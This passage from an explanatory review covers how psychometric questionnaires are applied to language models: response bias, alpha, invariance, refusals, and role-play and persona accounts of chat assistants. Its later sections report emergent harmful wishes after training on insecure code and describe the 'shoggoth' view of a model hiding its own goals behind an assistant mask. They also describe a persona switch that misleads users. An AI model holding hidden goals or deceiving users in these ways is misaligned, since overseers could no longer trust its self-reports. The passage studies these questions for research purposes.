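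They then calculated two scores from 80 of the statements. For the consistency score, they reversed the answers to negative statements and counted how many answers fell on the same side of the midpoint as most answers for that trait. They rescaled the count so that an even split scored about 0 and complete agreement scored 1. For the second score, they divided the statements into two matched halves and measured how closely the answers in one half tracked those in the other. They called this split-half reliability, although they calculated it for one respondent at a time.

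Sixteen people took the same test, with an average consistency of 0.73 and a minimum of 0.49. Their split-half scores averaged 0.69, with a minimum of 0.57. Ai and colleagues kept five models: GPT-4 (consistency 1.00), GPT-3.5-Turbo (0.97), ChatGLM3 (0.82), Vicuna-13b (0.79) and Vicuna-33b (0.64). They excluded Mistral-7b (0.46) and Zephyr-7b (0.28). They don't state an exact cut-off, but their decisions match a rule that a model must score at least as high as the lowest-scoring person. All seven models met that standard on the split-half score, so consistency seems to have decided the outcome.

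Mistral-7b appears to have missed the cutoff by one answer. Working backwards from the formula gives 59 of 80 answers on the more common side for Mistral-7b and 60 for the least consistent person. The cutoff was also the lowest score among only 16 people, so one more careless participant could have lowered it enough to admit Mistral-7b.

The comparison also favoured the models. Each person answered once, while the researchers asked each model ten times under each of five sets of instructions, discarded the unusable sets of answers and averaged the rest. Averaging cancels random errors, so a model could pass even if most of its sets of answers would have failed on their own. Removing the most one-sided sets first also made the remaining ones look more consistent, much like deleting the 8 contradictory pairs.

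If a model fails this test, its answers about a trait don't point in one direction even after averaging, so their mean is a poor summary of anything. Passing shows much less, since GPT-4's perfect consistency could come from a real disposition, from having learned which statements belong together, or from giving the more flattering answer every time. When Ai and colleagues compared questionnaire answers with choices between described actions, the two matched on only 57% of pairs for the five admitted models, compared with 85% for people.

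In a newer test of this kind, *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) created a group of respondents by giving models 627 personas. It required a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.70 on the generated answers, along with checks that the answers varied and that the subscales were distinct. Five of six models passed and went on to the main analysis. The paper treats alpha only as evidence that the answers moved together. One subscale had two items, and a model could get a perfect alpha on it by giving almost identical answers to both.

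### Refusals and missing answers

Recording the midpoint when a model refuses an item can distort its score. Suppose a model answers seven of ten extraversion items with a 4, after reverse-scoring, and refuses the other three. Its actual answers average 4, but filling the gaps with 3s lowers the average to (7 × 4 + 3 × 3)/10, or 3.7. The model then looks less extraverted than one that answered all ten items with a 4, although the only difference between them is the three refusals. The midpoint on the IPIP scale also means that a statement is neither accurate nor inaccurate, whereas a refusal may mean that the statement doesn't apply at all.

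Leaving out missing answers avoids inventing data, but it assumes they would have resembled the others. It can also change the test for everyone by removing whole questions. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compared language models with participants in the European Social Survey, and left a question out of the main analysis if any model refused it completely. The excluded questions included the two that people most often declined to answer: their position on a left-right scale (14.9% didn't answer) and how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment (13.2%). Both concern contested political topics, which are an important part of a comparison of values.

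Many researchers prefer to change the prompt so that the model answers. Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *AIPsychoBench*, gave six models 777 questions from 21 psychological scales. With the original questions alone, 70.12% of answers were usable on average. When they also asked each model to play someone taking a psychological test, the average rose to 90.40%. GPT-4's share of usable answers rose from 57% to 98%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 50% to 78%.

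Xie and colleagues argue that the role prompt introduced little bias. Across the 112 subscales, the average shift was 3.3% of the maximum score where scores rose and 2.1% where they fell. But 3.3% of a five-point scale is about 0.17 points, which is enough to matter when models differ only slightly. More importantly, they could calculate a shift only for questions that had a usable answer both with and without the role prompt. This excludes the questions that the model answered only when playing the role, which are the ones the prompt was meant to recover. A role prompt can change who is answering, so the bias in those recovered answers is unknown.

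The researchers used GPT-4o, one of the six models tested, to judge which answers were usable by checking whether each number agreed with the explanation beside it. They also regarded noncommittal answers as invalid, although a person can sincerely choose the neutral option. A higher rate of usable answers may therefore partly reflect pressure to take a position.

Having almost no missing answers can also be a problem, because some people have no opinion on a question and a simulation that produces one for everyone misrepresents them. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) gave models personas to simulate participants in the European Social Survey, with 14,000 answers to each question. On personal responsibility for the climate, Gemini gave one answer that didn't match an option and GPT-5-mini gave none, while 332 of the real participants said they didn't know, refused or gave no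 answer. On confidence in their ability to take part in politics, both models gave only usable answers, while 192 people gave no substantive answer. The counts aren't strictly comparable, because the models' figures count only replies that the software couldn't interpret.

Shao and colleagues instead treated answerability, meaning whether a model gives a usable answer at all, as a result in its own right. The rate of missing answers varied by language and topic. The models gave no usable answer to 17.16% of items in English and 9.48% in Chinese, and every model left more items unanswered in English. Kimi-K2 had the largest gap, at 34% in English and 6% in Chinese. More than a third of the extraversion items on one questionnaire went unanswered, compared with fewer than 3.4% of items on subjects such as sadistic impulses and social dominance.

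Using only the pattern of unanswered items, a computer program correctly identified which of the nine models had taken the tests about 67% to 78% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing. This shows that which items a model leaves unanswered is a repeatable property of the model under these conditions. The questionnaire scores alone gave an accuracy of 81% to 83%. Adding the missing answers raised this only to about 84%, so they add little to the scores if the only aim is to tell these models apart.

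Answerability rates also don't show why a model failed to answer. Shao and colleagues counted refusals, statements that an item doesn't apply to an AI, empty replies and formatting errors together. They limited replies to 32 tokens, so a model that began with a long explanation might have been cut off before giving a number. Their rates also changed when they repeated the test about two months later with a differently worded prompt, particularly on the IPIP questionnaire. An answerability rate, like a score, therefore needs to be reported with the prompt, the language and the number of attempts. The rates would be more informative if researchers separately counted refusals, replies of "this doesn't apply to me" and replies that the software couldn't read.

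### When exclusion is justified

When a connection fails or a reply is blank, researchers can still discard the result and ask again, as long as they do the same for every model and report how often it happened. They can also leave out whole models. A researcher comparing 50 models might decide beforehand to exclude any that give a number on the scale for fewer than 90% of items. If four models fail, the results for the other 46 are still sound, provided that the conclusion is about models that meet this standard and not about language models in general. The researcher should also report the four failures, because a developer choosing a model would want to know about them.

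An exclusion rule should test something other than the outcome that the researcher wants to measure. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl et al., 2024) had 19 models describe political figures and then assess how favourable each description was. It excluded the 14.26% of responses in which the model refused or its description didn't match the person's Wikipedia summary well enough. This rule is sensible because a description of the wrong person isn't evidence of the model's view of the intended one, and a model can pass or fail regardless of how favourable its description is. But if a model tends to refuse when asked about politicians whom its developer considers sensitive, removing the refusals also removes some evidence of ideology.

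In *Behavioral Coherence*, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was the only model that repeatedly refused to answer altogether, doing so at least once for 107 of the 627 personas. Refusals were more common for personas who were aged 15 to 18, had not finished high school or were very religious. If a researcher dropped those answers and then compared age groups or levels of religiosity, the groups would differ partly because of the model's refusals. The researchers reported the refusals as a separate result.

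A rule that removes a model's contradictory answers can't support a claim that the model is consistent, even if the researcher wrote it down in advance, because the rule guarantees that result. A researcher could reasonably leave out the same answers for a different purpose, such as finding out which topics a model answers most favourably, if they also report the results with those answers included. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, excluded refusals from its main analysis, then filled them in with the most common answer to the same item as a check. It compared 48 versions of the analysis, combining this choice with others, such as whether to keep items with fewer than five valid runs.

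## How a response bias can look like a reliable trait

A response bias is a tendency to favour one end of the scale, or one labelled option, regardless of what the item says. A model that answers 4 to every item on a five-point scale has such a bias, but its answers are perfectly repeatable. If all the items are forward-keyed, meaning that a higher answer always indicates more of the trait, its answers are also consistent with each other, and its score of 4 looks like a high level of the trait. Meyer and colleagues argue that most of the differences between language models' questionnaire scores come from response bias rather than personality.

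### Separating the trait from the bias

Their argument starts from an equation for a single answer:

xᵢⱼ = m + kⱼ(θᵢ − m) + bᵢ + εᵢⱼ

Here xᵢⱼ is respondent i's answer to item j, and m is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a 1-to-5 scale). The respondent's trait level is θᵢ, the response bias is bᵢ, and εᵢⱼ is noise. The keying, kⱼ, is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The equation resembles the one behind factor analysis, but it has a separate term for the bias instead of including it in the error term.

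A higher trait level raises answers to one kind of item and lowers answers to the other, while the bias shifts both in the same direction. A person with an extraversion level of 4 and no bias answers about 4 to "Start conversations" and about 2 to "Don't talk a lot". A bias of +0.5 raises these answers to about 4.5 and 2.5.

With enough items the noise averages out. Before any reverse-scoring, the respondent's mean answers to the forward-keyed items (F) and the reverse-keyed items (R) are then

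F = θ + b
R = 2m − θ + b

Subtracting one from the other removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait:

(F − R)/2 = θ − m
(F + R)/2 = m + b

So half the difference between the two answers is the trait's distance from the midpoint, and half their sum is the midpoint plus the bias. For the person who answered 4.5 and 2.5, half the difference is 1, so the trait is 3 + 1 = 4. Half the sum is 3.5, so the bias is 3.5 − 3 = 0.5.

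For the model that answers 4 to everything, F and R are both 4. Half the difference between them is zero, so the trait estimate is 3, the midpoint of the scale, and the bias is 1. A researcher who used only forward-keyed items would report an extraversion score of 4 and classify the model as an extravert. With only reverse-keyed items, the researcher would subtract each answer from 6, report a score of 2, and classify the same model as an introvert.

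The same problem affects behavioural tasks. If a researcher offers a series of lotteries and always labels the riskier one "B", a model that tends to answer "B" will appear to seek risk. Varying which lottery is labelled "B" separates a preference for risk from a preference for the letter. Meyer and colleagues call this "response orthogonality", meaning that the trait and the bias lead to opposite answers on some items. It is greatest when half the items are reverse-keyed.

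The equation is a simplification that assumes, for example, that forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items are equally easy to agree with. If the reverse-keyed items describe rare or extreme behaviour, an attentive respondent may firmly reject them all, and the equation will give a negative bias. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that they left out item difficulty and any preference for extreme or middle options. Giving people the same items helps, because a badly matched set should distort the human results too.

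### What the answers of 56 models showed

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 chat models, of which 46 were open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and ten were proprietary. They counted each model as one respondent and compared the models with 20,993 people who had taken the same questionnaire. For each trait, 40% to 60% of the items are reverse-keyed.

For each trait, they correlated the forward mean F with the reverse mean R across respondents. The correlation is negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait, because those with high forward means have low reverse means. It is positive if they differ mainly in bias, because the two means then rise and fall together.

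| Trait | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | −.73 | +.73 |
| Conscientiousness | −.74 | +.64 |
| Extraversion | −.75 | +.81 |
| Agreeableness | −.69 | +.61 |
| Neuroticism | −.82 | +.68 |

The share of the differences that comes from bias is (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation. For neuroticism, this share is 84% among the models and 9% among people. Across the five traits, it ranges from 81% to 90% among the models and from 9% to 16% among people.

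These percentages describe differences between models. Suppose two models both have an agreeableness level of 4.5, but one has a bias of +0.3 and the other −0.3. Bias then accounts for all of the difference between them, yet both are clearly agreeable. Bias could likewise account for most of the differences within a panel of similarly trained models that share a trait. In this panel, however, estimates for all five traits were mostly near the midpoint, so there is little sign of a strong shared personality.

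Five models answered all 300 items with the same number. Four of them have 8 billion parameters or fewer, but one, TildeOpen-30b, has 30 billion. Without these five, the correlations fall to between +.55 and +.74. Larger open models tended to have less bias, but the relationship was weak and not statistically significant for any trait.

The ten proprietary models, including three versions of Claude and three of GPT-5.4, did better. Their correlations were still positive but weaker, and Meyer and colleagues treat them as descriptive because ten models are too few for a separate test. The typical size of these models' bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness and was about double it on openness and extraversion. Meyer and colleagues also compared the models with the average of all the people and found them more biased on every trait. They prefer this comparison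 because it removes noise from the human answers. But averaging thousands of people also cancels real tendencies to agree or disagree, so people look less biased than they are individually. The claim that profiles are mostly artefacts therefore has much stronger support for the open models than for the best proprietary ones.

The choice of items still changed the proprietary models' profiles. Across 14 scales and tasks with both forward and reverse items, their average bias was 0.23, compared with 0.48 for the open models and 0.09 for the average person. The gap between a forward-only and a reverse-only profile is proportional to this bias. For the whole panel, the bias was larger on the risk instruments than on the personality ones, possibly because the training text contains more about personality tests.

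It isn't clear where the bias comes from. The panel included models with biases in both directions, whereas post-training that rewards agreement, the obvious explanation, should push all models towards the agreeing end. The bias doesn't seem to be random either, since each model's bias was fairly stable in direction and size within one questionnaire, though less so between questionnaires and behavioural tasks. The formula would count a preference for flattering answers as a trait rather than a bias, because the flattering answer is low for "I worry about things" and high for "I keep my cool".

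### Why a high alpha can mislead

Researchers often cite Cronbach's alpha as evidence that a scale is reliable. For items with equal variances, it depends only on the number of items, k, and the average correlation between pairs of items after reverse-scoring, r̄:

α = k r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) r̄)

Suppose the models in a panel are equally extraverted and differ only in response bias. They answer ten forward-keyed items, and their biases differ enough that every pair of items correlates at 0.6. Alpha is 6/(1 + 5.4), or 0.94, which most researchers would call excellent, even though the models don't differ in extraversion.

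Now suppose that five of the ten items are reverse-keyed and the models are exactly as biased as before. After reverse-scoring, a bias towards agreement raises the scores on one half of the test and lowers them on the other. Of the 45 pairs of items, the 20 with the same keying still correlate at +0.6, but the 25 with opposite keying correlate at −0.6. The average correlation is about −0.07 and alpha is −1.67. A share of variance can't be negative, so this value indicates that alpha's assumptions have failed.

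Meyer and colleagues found this pattern in real answers. They used 29 instruments, counting each of the Big Five traits as one; the other 24 were scales and tasks about risk-taking. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' answers had an average inter-item correlation of 0.61 and alphas of 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced instruments, the average correlation was close to zero and alpha fell as low as −0.52. Across all 29, the proportion of reverse-keyed items correlated with the average inter-item correlation at −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people.

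The correlation of −.95 is partly a result of arithmetic, because once bias is the main difference between respondents, mixing the keying has to reduce internal consistency, as in the example above. It therefore isn't separate evidence for a bias in the Big Five answers, but it does extend the finding to risk-taking and behavioural tasks. The correlation stayed between −.83 and −.95 across ten combinations of prompting conditions, including a running conversation and a reversed order of answer options.

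When Meyer and colleagues removed the negated items from the Big Five questionnaire, the correlations between forward and reverse means barely changed. This suggests that the correlations don't arise mainly because models misread the "not" in many reverse-keyed items.

Alpha can also be high despite a problem unrelated to keying. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) compared simulated respondents with real people on questions about using PCs and mobile devices. Alpha was near .94 for the simulated answers, within .02 of the human value, even though the simulated total scores had only about half the human variance. Alpha depends on the ratio of the item variances to the total-score variance, and both had shrunk by about the same proportion. The simulated scores were missing the bottom of the scale. Among 374 people who had not used the internet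 in the past month, 69% chose the lowest option for every PC item, but none of the 25 simulated people with the same background did.

### Whether a questionnaire works the same way in people and models

Before comparing a model's score with human norms, a researcher needs measurement invariance: respondents with the same trait level must be equally likely to give each answer, whatever group they belong to. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, express this as

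F(x | w, v) = F(x | w)

where F is the distribution of answers x, w is the trait level and v is the group. Once the trait level is known, the group should make no further difference. A response bias breaks the rule directly. A person and a model may both have a trait level of 3, but if the model has a bias of 1, it will answer about 4 where the person answers about 3.

Researchers normally test invariance in stages. They first check that the same factor model fits each group, then that the loadings are equal, and then that the items' baselines are equal. A difference in average scores reflects a difference in the trait only if both the loadings and the baselines are equal. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* applies a related method to individual items in a chemistry test and a university entrance exam to find questions that work differently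 for human learners and chatbots.

Strict invariance is a demanding standard even for people. *GYROval* notes that researchers who compare cultures disagree about whether they need it, and that a widely used index of "emancipative values" lacks it across countries. A model that lacks it may be no worse than many human populations. But the early experiments with language models had problems at the first stage, before the loadings could be compared.

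Sühr and colleagues began by measuring what they called agree bias in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. They reverse-scored the answers to the fifty-item IPIP questionnaire and subtracted the average for reverse-keyed items from the average for forward-keyed ones. In the notation above, this is

F − (6 − R) = F + R − 6 = 2b

so their index is exactly twice the bias that Meyer and colleagues later defined. It was 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 and 0.6 for GPT-4, equivalent to biases of 0.75 and 0.3. The average for about a million people was close to zero. The first two models were well outside the human range, but GPT-4's bias was higher than that of only 89% of people, which is not unusual enough to be statistically significant. All three models leaned towards agreement, whereas the later panel of 56 included models that leaned the other way.

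In the second experiment, the researchers gave the models a newer 60-item Big Five questionnaire and tried to recover its five factors. Factor analysis requires answers that vary, but without personas the models gave the same answer to most items every time, even when the researchers raised the temperature of the two GPT models to 1. They therefore gave each model 100 short character descriptions, such as a vegan with a marketing job who practises yoga daily, and treated each description as a respondent.

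The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how well a proposed set of factors reproduces the correlations in the data. Its maximum is 1, and researchers usually want at least .95. The results below are from tests in which each item had its own fresh context.

| Respondents | Alpha | CFI, one factor per trait | CFI, all five traits together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | .85 | .47 | .29 |
| GPT-3.5 | .70 | .51 | .24 |
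| GPT-4 | .90 | .74 | .53 |
| People | .87 | .79 | .71 |

GPT-4's alpha is slightly higher than people's, but alpha measures reliability only if the items measure one factor about equally well, and the fit indices don't support that. The human answers also miss the .95 standard in both columns, and GPT-4 comes close to them on the simplest statistical model, but the two differ on more realistic ones. Splitting each trait into three narrower ones raised the human CFI to .90 and lowered GPT-4's to .50. Adding a factor for the tendency to agree brought the human fit to about the accepted level, while for the language models the calculation failed to reach a solution.

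The failure deserves limited weight. A hundred respondents is a small sample for 60 items, and the personas were mostly lists of hobbies and jobs, which may not differ much in personality. The researchers also recorded unusable answers as 3s.

Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, sampled repeatedly from three GPT models to get varied answers. They gave each model two questionnaires in a single prompt, about 400 times, at random temperatures between 0 and 1. One questionnaire measures six personality traits, including honesty-humility, and the other measures darker traits such as cruelty and entitlement. They also gave both questionnaires to 365 people.

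Factor analysis was impossible for GPT-4 Turbo because it gave identical answers to some items in every run. On the dark traits questionnaire, GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's answers to different items also had too little in common for factor analysis. On the personality questionnaire, the theoretical factors fitted the human answers moderately (CFI .75), but the same analysis produced impossible correlations above 1 for GPT-3.5 and no solution for GPT-4. When Peereboom and colleagues instead derived the factors from the data, the items mostly grouped by trait for humans. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items, whatever trait they belonged to.

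A factor defined by keying suggests that the items' format mattered more than their content. But a simple bias should also affect the forward-keyed items, in the opposite direction after reverse-scoring, so the result does not quite match the bias equation. A more basic problem is that repeated runs of a single respondent differ only by error, so no trait factor could appear even if the questionnaire worked perfectly. Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on treating a model as a population.

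Under ordinary scoring, GPT-3.5 scored higher than people on sadistic cruelty and entitlement rage, and a researcher who looked only at averages might have reported a dangerous model. But GPT-3.5's runs with higher scores on dark traits also had higher scores for honesty-humility, with correlations of about +.4, while among people those correlations ranged from −.33 to −.57. It is hard to see how a single disposition could raise a model's scores on both cruelty and humility.

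Later results are mixed. *Fingerprinting LLMs through Survey Item Factor Correlation* (2025) found that none of six models reproduced the four styles in a humour questionnaire, although subsamples of the human participants agreed closely with one another. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which tested 37 models as substitutes for survey participants, the models preserved the factor structure of a questionnaire about work performance. On one about work engagement, the average similarity to the human factors was even higher, at .859 out of 1, but random patterns scored .764 and ten of the models did no better than chance. A high similarity score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score for random patterns. On all four questionnaires in the study, the models' answers also depended more heavily on one general factor than human answers did.

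Ability tests avoid part of the problem because their questions have right answers, so agreeing with everything earns no credit. Even so, the structure found in people's scores doesn't carry over reliably to models. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) analysed scores from 591 models and found a very strong general factor, meaning that models good at one test tended to be good at the others. But the more detailed human-style model, with separate abilities beneath the general one, gave no interpretable solution. *CogBattery* (2026) compared 54 models with groups of people on cognitive tasks. Tasks expected to group together did so more clearly among people, but the uncertainty was large enough that there may be no difference. Models may well share part of the human structure, but the evidence is too weak to say how much.

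### From matching answers to a trait

A researcher who reads a high alpha as evidence that models have a trait is relying on five claims.

1. Answers to the scale's items rise and fall together across respondents. Anyone can check this from the data, and on forward-keyed scales it is often true of language models.
2. Something that the items have in common causes the pattern. This is a reasonable inference, because independent noise would leave the items uncorrelated.
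3. The common cause depends on what the items say. The argument breaks here for most of the panel that Meyer and colleagues tested, since a preference for high or low numbers has the same effect. A scale with only forward-keyed items can't reveal the mistake.
4. The cause is the trait that the scale measures in people. Balanced keying is not enough to establish this, because a model may simply have learned which answers usually go together. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* gave 14 models the answers of 272 real people on one psychological scale and had them predict the same people's answers on six others. The predictions reproduced the human correlations between scales and exaggerated them. That coherence came from the people's answers and the models' knowledge of human psychology, and it required no personality in the models.
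5. The trait belongs to the model and lasts beyond the questionnaire. When the variation comes from personas, as in the second experiment by Sühr and colleagues, even a perfect set of five factors could describe the characters in the prompts. Whether a disposition extends beyond the test also requires evidence about behaviour, which no internal-consistency figure contains.

### A faulty instrument or no stable dispositions

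If questionnaires designed for humans fail to detect traits in models, the questionnaires may be unsuitable or the models may have no stable traits. Meyer and colleagues consider both explanations and do not choose between them.

Many of the items written for humans presuppose a body or a will, so better items might produce better answers, and there is some evidence that other formats do. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes a method that infers values from a model's free-form text and largely reproduces the arrangement of values that psychologists expect. It also describes a personality test in which models choose between actions in detailed scenarios, and the resulting traits were related in plausible ways. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) derived its factors from models' own answers. Five factors appeared in both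 halves of the data and mostly survived when the researchers left out one developer's models at a time. A single bias towards high or low numbers would not produce five distinct factors, but the overall fit of the five-factor model was still below the usual standard.

Rewriting human test items may not be enough. In *Personality Without Persons?*, the original Big Five items did not meet an acceptable standard of relevance, but versions adapted for language models could. Yet in the models' answers, four of the five traits were almost indistinguishable, with correlations of at least .92, and differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variation in scores. A preference for socially desirable answers could produce this overlap between traits.

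The argument that models lack stable dispositions is based on how much their behaviour depends on context. Developers train them to adapt to the prompt, so little may stay the same from one conversation to another except tendencies that training produced, such as helpfulness. But those tendencies are themselves dispositions. The response bias is arguably another, since it is fairly stable within a questionnaire, although personality tests aren't designed to measure it. Meyer and colleagues warn against concluding too early that models have no dispositions at all.

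Telling the two explanations apart will take tests that suit models and can separate content from bias. Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the answer scale on half the items of an existing questionnaire, which would take less work than writing new reverse-keyed items, but they have not tried it. They also point to a newer approach that collects a model's judgements of more than 100,000 words. It separates what all models agree on from each model's general preference for high or low ratings, which leaves word-by-word differences where individuality might show.

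## Who answers when the model speaks as a helpful assistant

A chat model's answers may describe the character its developer trained it to present rather than the system that produces the character. This is the role-play problem, and it would remain even if the model understood every test item, had no response bias and gave the same answers every time.

### An actor fills in a form

Suppose an actor is playing a shy clerk and stays in character between scenes. A researcher who doesn't know this gives her the fifty IPIP items, and she answers each one as the clerk would. She gives "Start conversations" a 1 and "Don't talk a lot" a 5, which results in a very low extraversion score. A month later she is still in the role and gives the same answers, even though she is very outgoing at home.

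If an actor answers a questionnaire in character as a clerk, her score describes the clerk well but is badly wrong about her. Attention checks wouldn't detect this because she paid attention. Pairs of opposite statements and a retest wouldn't detect it either, because the clerk is consistent.

The actor isn't lying. A liar gives an answer he believes is false in order to mislead, but the actor's answers would mislead nobody who knew about the role. She also isn't faking good, which means shifting answers towards whatever makes a good impression, because shyness doesn't make an especially good one. But role-play and faking can occur together. If the script has the clerk applying for a job, he might exaggerate how organised he is, and the actor would faithfully write down his exaggerations. Asking for honest answers might then correct them without bringing the actor out of her role.

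The comparison with an actor is imperfect because an actor has her own personality offstage, and it isn't obvious that a language model has one apart from the roles it plays.

### How training produces the assistant

A base model can work as a crude chatbot with no further training. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain how in *The Persona Selection Model*, a post on an Anthropic research blog. A developer writes a dialogue between a user and an assistant, often including sample exchanges in which the assistant is helpful, and ends it with the real user's question. The most plausible continuation is a helpful assistant's reply, so the base model tends to produce one. Post-training then refines the assistant's turns.

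The finished chatbot's software still places each message in the user's turn of a dialogue, and the model generates the assistant's turn. So if a researcher sends the party item without a persona prompt, the answer comes from the trained persona. This is also true if the researcher tells the model to answer as itself. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) recorded the default behaviour of three open models with instructions such as "Respond as yourself" and with no system prompt, and treated the behaviour in both cases as the assistant persona's.

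Post-training can also determine how a model answers particular test items. Marks and colleagues list several ways a developer could handle questions about emotion, such as training the model to deny having emotions or to give a set reply that the matter is unclear. A model trained to deny emotions would presumably reject "Often feel blue" and get a low neuroticism score, which would mostly reflect the developer's decision.

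But developers don't fully control the character. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* calls the shaping of a model's traits "more of an art than a science". Marks and colleagues describe a Claude model that was running a vending machine business and told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. They attribute this to the model building the assistant partly from human characters in its training text. A 4 on the party item could have the same cause, since friendly, helpful people in that text have usually been to parties.

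### What base models can show

It might seem better to test the base model, before anyone has taught it a role. But a base model has no default character to test. A questionnaire in its context could be part of a student's completed form, a novel or a psychology textbook, and the model's prediction allows for all of them. If c stands for a possible character, the probability of an answer x is roughly

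P(x | text) = Σ P(c | text) × P(x | c, text)

where the sum runs over all the characters who might be answering. Suppose the text leaves the model evenly split between an outgoing respondent who would answer 5 and a shy one who would answer 1. The average answer is 3, which describes neither of them. A sentence about a crowded party earlier in the text would change the weights and therefore the score. So a base model's answers depend on which respondent the text suggests, and they are no closer to an undisguised self-report than the assistant's are.

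Base models are more useful for finding out what post-training changed. Marks and colleagues wrote texts in which a user flips a coin to decide between two tasks, and stopped each text just before the result. One task was something Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer, such as a probability problem about dice, and the other was something it tends to avoid, such as writing a program for poisoning a city's water. With those two tasks, the model continued with the result that led to the dice problem 88% of the time and the result that led to the poisoning program 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the text, the post-trained model systematically favoured the preferred task, while its base model typically gave each result a probability of about 50%.

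The preference therefore came from post-training. It also appeared in the user's turn, so post-training had affected more than the assistant's turns.

### Role-play without an actor

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) propose describing a chatbot's behaviour as role-play. People can then use ordinary words such as "believes" and "wants" for the character without applying them literally to the network. They compare the model to an improvising performer who, unlike an actor with a script, doesn't settle on one well-defined part in advance.

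Their example is the game of twenty questions. A user tells a chatbot to think of an object and then asks yes-or-no questions about it. When the user gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well, because it never chose one at the start and each answer only narrowed the set of possible objects.

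When a model takes a personality questionnaire in one long conversation, each answer could likewise rule out some of the characters the model might be playing. The completed questionnaire could then suggest a definite personality even if none was fixed before the first question. If the answers are still consistent when each question is asked in a separate conversation, the prompt or the training must have fixed that much of the character beforehand.

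Shanahan and colleagues argue that a base model has no authentic voice or personality of its own beneath the characters it plays, and that "it is role-play all the way down". If they are right, there is no true respondent behind the answers to a questionnaire. But their paper is about base models. They say it is unclear how later training affects the role-play metaphor, and suggest that the distinction between the characters and the system that simulates them may start to break down.

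### Persona selection and its rivals

Marks and colleagues extend the idea to trained chatbots. In their account, pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. They treat each training example as evidence about what the assistant is like. They credit the main parts of this account to Shanahan and colleagues, among others.

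This would explain an otherwise odd result. Researchers trained models to write insecure computer code in reply to ordinary requests, and the models then expressed wishes to harm people in unrelated conversations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model starts out 99% confident that the assistant is well-meaning and 1% confident that it is malicious. A well-meaning assistant would insert a security hole without being asked 0.1% of the time, and a malicious one 20% of the time. After one such example, the probability that the assistant is malicious is

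(0.01 × 0.20) / (0.01 × 0.20 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.67

If the user asks for insecure code, either assistant might write it, so the example is little evidence of malice. When researchers added such requests to the training prompts, the models did not become broadly harmful. Marks and colleagues think it is too strong to treat all later training as this kind of updating, partly because post-trained models contain some internal features that their base models lack. But if the account is roughly right, training a model only on code could change its score on a questionnaire about manipulativeness.

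It is uncertain how much of a chatbot's behaviour the assistant persona explains. At one extreme is the view that the model has goals of its own and plays the assistant only as long as that serves them. People illustrate this view with a shoggoth, a tentacled monster wearing a friendly mask. If this view is right, a questionnaire would measure the persona and miss the model's own goals. At the other extreme is the view that the model is like an operating system, which runs the assistant as a program and has no aims itself. In that case, the assistant's goals would be the only ones to measure.

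Between these extremes, post-training might create a simple mechanism that selects which character answers. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. The developer trains it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches, the chatbot misleads the user although neither character is dishonest. A questionnaire on honesty might get truthful answers from both and fail to detect the problem.

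The evidence doesn't show which of these views is right. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without the usual dialogue format, and the model treated the request as part of a data file and continued the file, much as a base model would. They read this as evidence against a strong shoggoth view, since a system with its own goals might show them outside the dialogue too. The coin-flip result is some evidence for the shoggoth view, though they note that it could also come from the assistant's traits carrying over into other text.

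### The assistant axis

Lu and colleagues studied how three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, represent the assistant internally. They had each model play 275 roles, including a consultant, a jester and a ghost, and answer 240 questions under several prompts per role. As a model generates text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers called activations. For each role, the researchers averaged the activations over only the replies in which the model took on the role. Each average is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

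They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical or dramatic characters to roles such as evaluator and consultant. The default assistant lay almost at the consultant end. On a scale where 0 is the edge of the range of roles and 0.5 is the middle, its position was 0.03, compared with 0.27 to 0.50 on the next nine directions. The researchers calculated these directions from the roles alone, so the method did not force the assistant to the edge.

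For the rest of their experiments they defined the assistant axis more simply:

axis = average activations as the assistant − average activations in other roles

Steering means adding or subtracting this direction while a model runs. When the researchers steered Qwen away from the assistant and told it that it was a debugger, it gave its name as Alex Carter and claimed over ten years' experience. Without steering, it had identified itself as Qwen, a language model.

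They also took the axis from two chat models, added it to the corresponding base models, and had the base models complete sentences such as "I would describe myself as". Both then mentioned agreeable traits such as kindness more often. Gemma also mentioned outgoing and anxious traits less often, and Llama mentioned creative and curious traits less often. Some of a chat model's questionnaire profile may therefore belong to a type of helpful human that the base model had already learned from its training text.

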